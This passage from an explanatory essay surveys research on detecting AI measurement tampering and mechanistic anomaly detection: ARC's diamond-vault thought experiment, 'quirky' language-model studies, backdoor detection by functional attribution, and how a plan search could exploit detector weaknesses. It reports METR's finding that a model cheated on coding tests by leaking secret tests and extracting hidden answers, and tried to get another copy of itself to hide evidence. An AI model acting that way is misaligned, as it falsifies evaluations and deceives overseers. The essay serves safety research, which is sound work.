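Training an AI system against such a detector could also deprive the detector of training data. The system would learn to avoid tampering that produces mixed readings, because those earn no reward. The developers would have many real successes and perhaps many perfect fakes, but few examples of the partial tampering that the evidence probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write such examples, or that developers could train a model to tamper in a setting where it does little harm.

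An important advantage of the detectors for an outcome check is that they work before anyone carries out the plan, using only its description and the predictor's internal state. However, their training data include the measured results of untrusted plans, some of which involved successful tampering, so they share the drawback of retraining a predictor on real failures.

Roger and colleagues accept a small amount of tampering during training because they mainly want to stop failures that individually do little damage. Judging dangerous plans in advance would require a much more reliable predictor and detector. They add that the two might fail together on the plans that matter most, for instance if the predictor and the system proposing the plans worked together.

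Other researchers made little use of the datasets at first. Roger and colleagues had hoped for experiments in which a model has a reason to tamper with the measurements and understands the situation well enough to do it. Examples of such tampering have since begun to appear in commercial models.

### Models that cheat on their tests

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests the capabilities of AI models, reported that it could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

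METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, one model that METR tested hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the same model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents.

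The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

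The raw scores therefore give an estimate at least 24 times as high as METR's usual method does. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Even the lowest could overstate honest performance, because any cheating that METR missed counts as a success.

In METR's examples, a model games its measurements to score well. The test scores are supposed to indicate that the model can do the task, but a model can get the same scores by finding the answers. The examples don't show how often a model would cheat in ordinary work. METR believes the wording of the tasks and the model's instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the published account, although METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

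OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol also describes instances of cheating on tasks, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

Detectors can do well on agent runs of this kind. METR (2025) published a dataset of runs with both natural and prompted examples of problem behaviour, and tested language models as monitors. The best monitors reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 on their target behaviour. These results cover only runs that people had fully reviewed, because METR estimated that 6 percent of the labels on the other runs were wrong.

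For 4,426 of the runs, the dataset includes the agent's written reasoning, which may reveal what the agent is trying to do. Reasoning may not stay this informative, so METR also made four altered versions of it, for example by shortening it, making it vaguer or mixing languages, to study how well monitors perform when it is harder to understand.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, partly because OpenAI had not trained the model to make its reasoning look better. But in one incident that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection. Roger and colleagues' examples couldn't test for this, because they don't change in response to a detector.

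METR's monitors also had an easier task than an outcome check would. They judged agents that had already acted, so they could use the agents' commands and submitted code. An outcome check based only on predicted test results would have neither.

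## Asking whether the predictor expects a good result for the usual reason

Before anyone carries out a plan, the closest substitute for an agent's commands is the predictor's calculation. That calculation may differ between a real success and a faked one even when the forecast readings are the same. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu, Paul Christiano proposed comparing these calculations.

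Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the output looks ordinary. Used in an outcome check, it would still test for typicality, but by comparing how the predictor made a forecast with how it made its forecasts for known good cases. Dirtiness probing is a rough version of this. Christiano wanted an explanation of the calculation itself, which is more demanding.

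### Why the camera usually shows a diamond

Christiano starts with cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there. The predictor's forecasts for these cases have a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it barely changes from one frame to the next.

Someone then has to explain why the predictor produces this pattern. Training rewarded it for matching reality, where diamonds stay where they are, but training also rewards correct forecasts of false images, so citing training doesn't distinguish real diamonds from false images. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, which refers only to the model's weights and the cases it receives. A simple predictor might have a variable for each object and assume that objects persist. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be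 that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so every frame looks the same.

When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new plan, we check whether the same explanation holds. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The original atoms are gone, and the picture stays the same only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in the same way.

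An altered camera makes a different step of the explanation fail. Light from the diamond normally determines what the camera shows, but if someone feeds the camera a recording, nothing in the room affects the picture.

Christiano argues that even a copy of the diamond with every atom in the right place would fail the test. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. In this case the disturbance was huge, and the robber arranged for it to leave everything as it was.

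He suspects that if someone stole the diamond, it could not still appear on camera for the usual reason. If he is right, the check could detect the theft without a reporter, so there would be no risk of training a human simulator by mistake.

### Unusual inputs and unusual calculations

Ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that are unlike earlier ones. Suppose the owners light the vault green for a holiday. The images would be unlike any in the trusted cases, but the diamond would still appear because light reflects off it. A plan to service the cameras might resemble many earlier maintenance plans and still leave a recording playing. An outlier detector could flag the green light and miss the recording, whereas a check on the predictor's reasons should flag only the recording.

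More formally, let f(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to the diamond appearing on camera under plan x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new plan x*, the check asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the usual reasons. For example, suppose the average is 0.9 and the new plan gets 0.999. In the trusted cases, the probability varies because some locks are better than others. If the new plan includes a better lock that accounts for the whole increase of 0.099, the plan passes. If the lock accounts for only 0.01, something else must account for the remaining 0.089, and it might be a screen in front of the camera.

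### What is still missing

Nobody can carry out this procedure yet. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center was working on three unsolved problems: defining an explanation, attributing a single forecast to parts of that explanation, and finding explanations for real networks.

Requiring a proof would be too strict, because nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network make objects persist. ARC was looking for a weaker kind of argument that gives a reasonable estimate but can be overturned by new information. In an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that formalizing this kind of reasoning would define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

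Attribution is difficult because an explanation usually has many parts, and some of them may be bad. Even if no trusted case involves tampering, the predictor may give tampering a small probability. Christiano proposes that the developers choose a small share, ε, that they are confident is larger than the combined share of all the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the total could then be the complete set of good ones. The developers accept a plan only if every such set explains why it works.

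When each plan works for a single reason, this amounts to accepting only reasons with a share larger than ε. The shares in this table are made up.

| Why the predictor expects to see the diamond | Share of the total | Verdict if ε is 1% | Verdict if ε is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| The lock holds | 9.4% | Accept | Accept |
| A trap door catches the thief | 0.5% | Reject | Accept |
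| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.1% | Reject | Reject |

Setting ε to 0.2 percent works here because tampering is rarer than that and every good reason is more common. But there may be no such value. Christiano imagines a predictor with a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. The method couldn't distinguish any single kind from tampering. He considers these false alarms manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, or ask the AI system for plans that work for much the same mix of reasons as the trusted cases. A harder problem is that real explanations don't divide neatly into separate reasons with shares that add up to 100 percent.

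Even with a definition and a method of attribution, someone would still have to find the explanation for a particular network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this would be impossible. He was still optimistic about the approach, partly because he suspected that no other method would reveal the predictor's latent knowledge in cases where the search for explanations failed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made little progress on anomaly detection itself. The ARC researcher who described the center's agenda in 2026 lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. According to this researcher, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Many colleagues are still optimistic, but the researcher can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

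### Good plans that work for a new reason

The trap door in the table illustrates a serious objection. Suppose that in every trusted case, the camera showed the diamond because no thief came. If a thief does come and a clever defence stops him, the camera shows the diamond for a new reason, and the check may reject the defence along with the screen. Christiano considers this a more severe problem than false alarms from rare but familiar reasons.

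One reply is that a restricted system could still be very useful, because it could protect the diamond in ways that no person understands, as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. Developers could also ask a person to review unusual plans, but this doesn't help with the vault, where people can't judge the most complicated plans.

Christiano's main reply uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports whether anything has disturbed it.

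| What happens | Why the camera looks right | Why the plate looks right | Does the diamond's safety explain both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | The diamond is in place | The diamond is in place | Yes |
| A new defence stops a thief | The diamond is in place | The diamond is in place | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings | There is a screen | There is a weight on the plate | No |

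In the trusted cases, the two readings agree because both depend on the diamond. The new defence comes earlier in the chain of causes, so it doesn't change why they agree, but the thief has to fake each reading separately.

The thief is also a common cause of both fakes, so the test has to leave that link out. It does this by searching for the explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between the two new readings, while still accounting for the trusted cases and for each new reading separately. An explanation of the fakes can include the facts that the thief put up a screen and that the thief put a weight on the plate, without including why the readings agree, so the test rejects the plan. Any explanation of the readings under the new defence has to include the fact that the defence kept the diamond in place. To account for the trusted cases, it must already include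 the fact that a diamond in place makes the readings agree.

ARC had mostly set this idea aside in 2022, because its success depends on details of explanation and attribution that nobody had settled. Christiano doubts that the problem can be fixed at all if there is only one sensor.

### Language models that answer as Alice or Bob

Researchers can test simpler detectors without a theory of explanation. They need a model that answers in two different ways, and to know which way it used each time. EleutherAI, an AI research group, helped create such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023).

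"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. On addition questions, for example, Bob increases the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26.

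Mallen and colleagues first tested whether a model still represents the right answer while it answers as Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained to match Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 at identifying true statements, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between those two. When the training and test questions did not differ in difficulty, the best method recovered 89 percent.

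The models' internal calculations therefore often contained the right answer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

Mallen and colleagues then built an anomaly detector. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list of numbers, x. They calculated the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The anomaly score for a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

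√((x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ))

This measures distance relative to normal variation. If one number usually varies by 1 and another, unrelated number usually varies by 5, a change of 3 is a distance of 3 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95 and were close to perfect on most tasks. Results were weakest on capital cities, science questions and book authors, where the two best versions scored between 0.75 and 0.90. The models' behavior as Alice and as Bob also differed less on those three tasks.

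### More names and lower scores

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out a weakness in the test behind these promising results. Every trusted prompt mentioned Alice and every anomalous one mentioned Bob, so a detector could score well just by flagging any name other than Alice, which is ordinary outlier detection.

They therefore used 16 names for each character. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test used hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. When they compared the two versions of the test on one model, Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many tasks.

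Johnston and colleagues tried many different detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these use activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Others estimate how much the answer would change if part of the network behaved differently. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the researchers used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. These are some of the average AUROCs.

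| What the detector examines | How it scores a case | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Effects of parts of the network on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effects of parts of the network on a probe's accuracy | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Features extracted from the activations | Number of features never active in trusted cases | Not reported | 0.74 |
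| Similarity to activations on common misconceptions | Probe score | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Effect of rephrasing the question | Size of the change in the answer | 0.51 | Not reported |
| Activations, including those on unlabelled test questions | Quantum entropy, which looks for directions with unusually large variation | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The detector in the last row had an advantage because it could learn from an unlabeled mixture of normal and anomalous cases. Developers could use it to gradually reduce a recurring problem, but it would be less useful for catching the first dangerous plan.

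An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance but low for a safety check. If the scores for normal and anomalous cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector that rejects 5 percent of the normal cases would catch about 43 percent of the anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would catch about 26 percent.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Average over detectors, Mistral | Average over detectors, Llama |
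|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detector for each arithmetic task scored at least 0.97 with both models. On the other tasks, the average for Llama was close to chance or below it.

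Some of these failures have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama didn't learn to answer differently as Bob on the science and hemisphere questions, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also failed to learn the sentence task. In the science and population sets, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so a detector trained on the easy questions could flag the normal test questions as unusual too. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for sentiment, and the average detector still scored only 0.53.

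Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral barely learned to behave differently as Bob in modular addition, yet the average AUROC was 0.88. The detectors were probably responding to something other than the faulty rule, possibly the names again.

For Mistral, the activation detector with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, compared with 0.79 where their answers differ. This is encouraging because an outcome check on the vault also has to distinguish two ways of arriving at the same forecast. But the detector would flag Bob even when he is right, just as a check on the vault might flag a good new defence.

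Trying more detectors of the same kind seems unlikely to help much, because the scores of different activation detectors were correlated across tasks, with correlations of up to 0.99. Detectors based on effects within the network gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60 in one comparison, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve performance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low.

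### Comparing a case with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses a model's outputs rather than its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how they affect the outputs. If two cases depend on the same parts of the model, a change that disturbs one should also disturb the other.

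For each altered version of the model, they calculate a loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to a particular output. For a trusted example, this is the known correct output. For a new case, it is whatever the original model produced, right or wrong. The score is the average correlation between the new case's losses and those of the trusted examples:

score(x) = average over z of corr<sub>w</sub>[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

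Here z is a trusted example, x is the new case, ŷ is the original model's output for x, w is the set of altered weights and ℓ is the loss. A low score suggests an anomaly, as in this made-up example with four altered versions of the model.

| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
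| New case that uses the same parts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New case that uses other parts | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The method uses trusted examples in place of a written explanation. Keenan and colleagues tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method detected this with an AUROC of 0.98, while four activation-based detectors scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

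It also separated Bob from Alice perfectly on addition, but under easier conditions than in the 2025 study. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, there were only two names, and the detector could compare all the test cases with each other. Some of the detectors in the 2025 study also scored 1.0 on addition.

The method also distinguished adversarial images from ordinary ones, with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 depending on how the images were made. Adversarial robot plans are similar to adversarial images, so checking the predictor's reasons might catch some of them too, though Keenan and colleagues didn't test world models used for planning. The check might not have helped on Wall, where faulty labels taught the model one wrong rule for all movements. The model may therefore have predicted success in the same way for working and failing plans.

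The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on a small language model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. At that rate, checking all 9,000 action sequences that CEM considers for one plan would take 30 hours, so an outcome check could probably apply the method only to finished plans.

The developers must trust both the model's outputs on the trusted examples and how it produced them. In one image test, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the trusted examples with ones that contained the trigger, and the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

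### Searching against the detector

None of these experiments included an optimizer that searches for plans the detector will pass. If a plan has to pass the detector, the search can exploit the detector's mistakes as well as the predictor's. Even if the search gets no feedback from the detector, it can still choose a bad plan when the detector misses a few, as in the example with a million plans.

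Activation-based detectors have exploitable weaknesses. Keenan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models behaved harmfully while their internal activity looked normal to such detectors. Their own method still worked on a model altered to evade activation-based detection. But they didn't test it on a model altered to evade their method, so the result doesn't show that the method would withstand a search directed against it.

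With a complete explanation, the search would in principle have nothing to exploit. If the diamond can appear on camera for the usual reason only when it is there, any plan that passes the check keeps the diamond in place. But the detectors researchers have built measure only statistical resemblance to trusted cases, so a plan could resemble those cases without working for the same reason.

Using different kinds of detector together would make it harder for the search to find a plan that gets past them. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector on every case and their slower method only on the suspicious ones. This saves time, but the slower method is never run on a plan that gets past the fast one. Running both on the final plan would be safer for an outcome check, though a strong enough search might still find a plan that passes both.

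Developers could also keep the detector out of the search and use it only to check the finished plan. But like a held-out camera, it becomes less useful each time they reject a plan and search again.

Christiano suggests a demanding test for such detectors, in which the defender commits to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to hide a backdoor in the model. If defenders could pass this test reliably, he would take it as meaningful evidence that they can tell a model's mechanisms apart.

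The researcher who described the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current agenda argues that inspecting a finished model wouldn't help if its weights were scrambled thoroughly enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record new structure as it forms, which the researcher believes is necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary. If so, anyone who wants to check a predictor's reasons would need access to its training, and the developers would have to monitor that training from the start.
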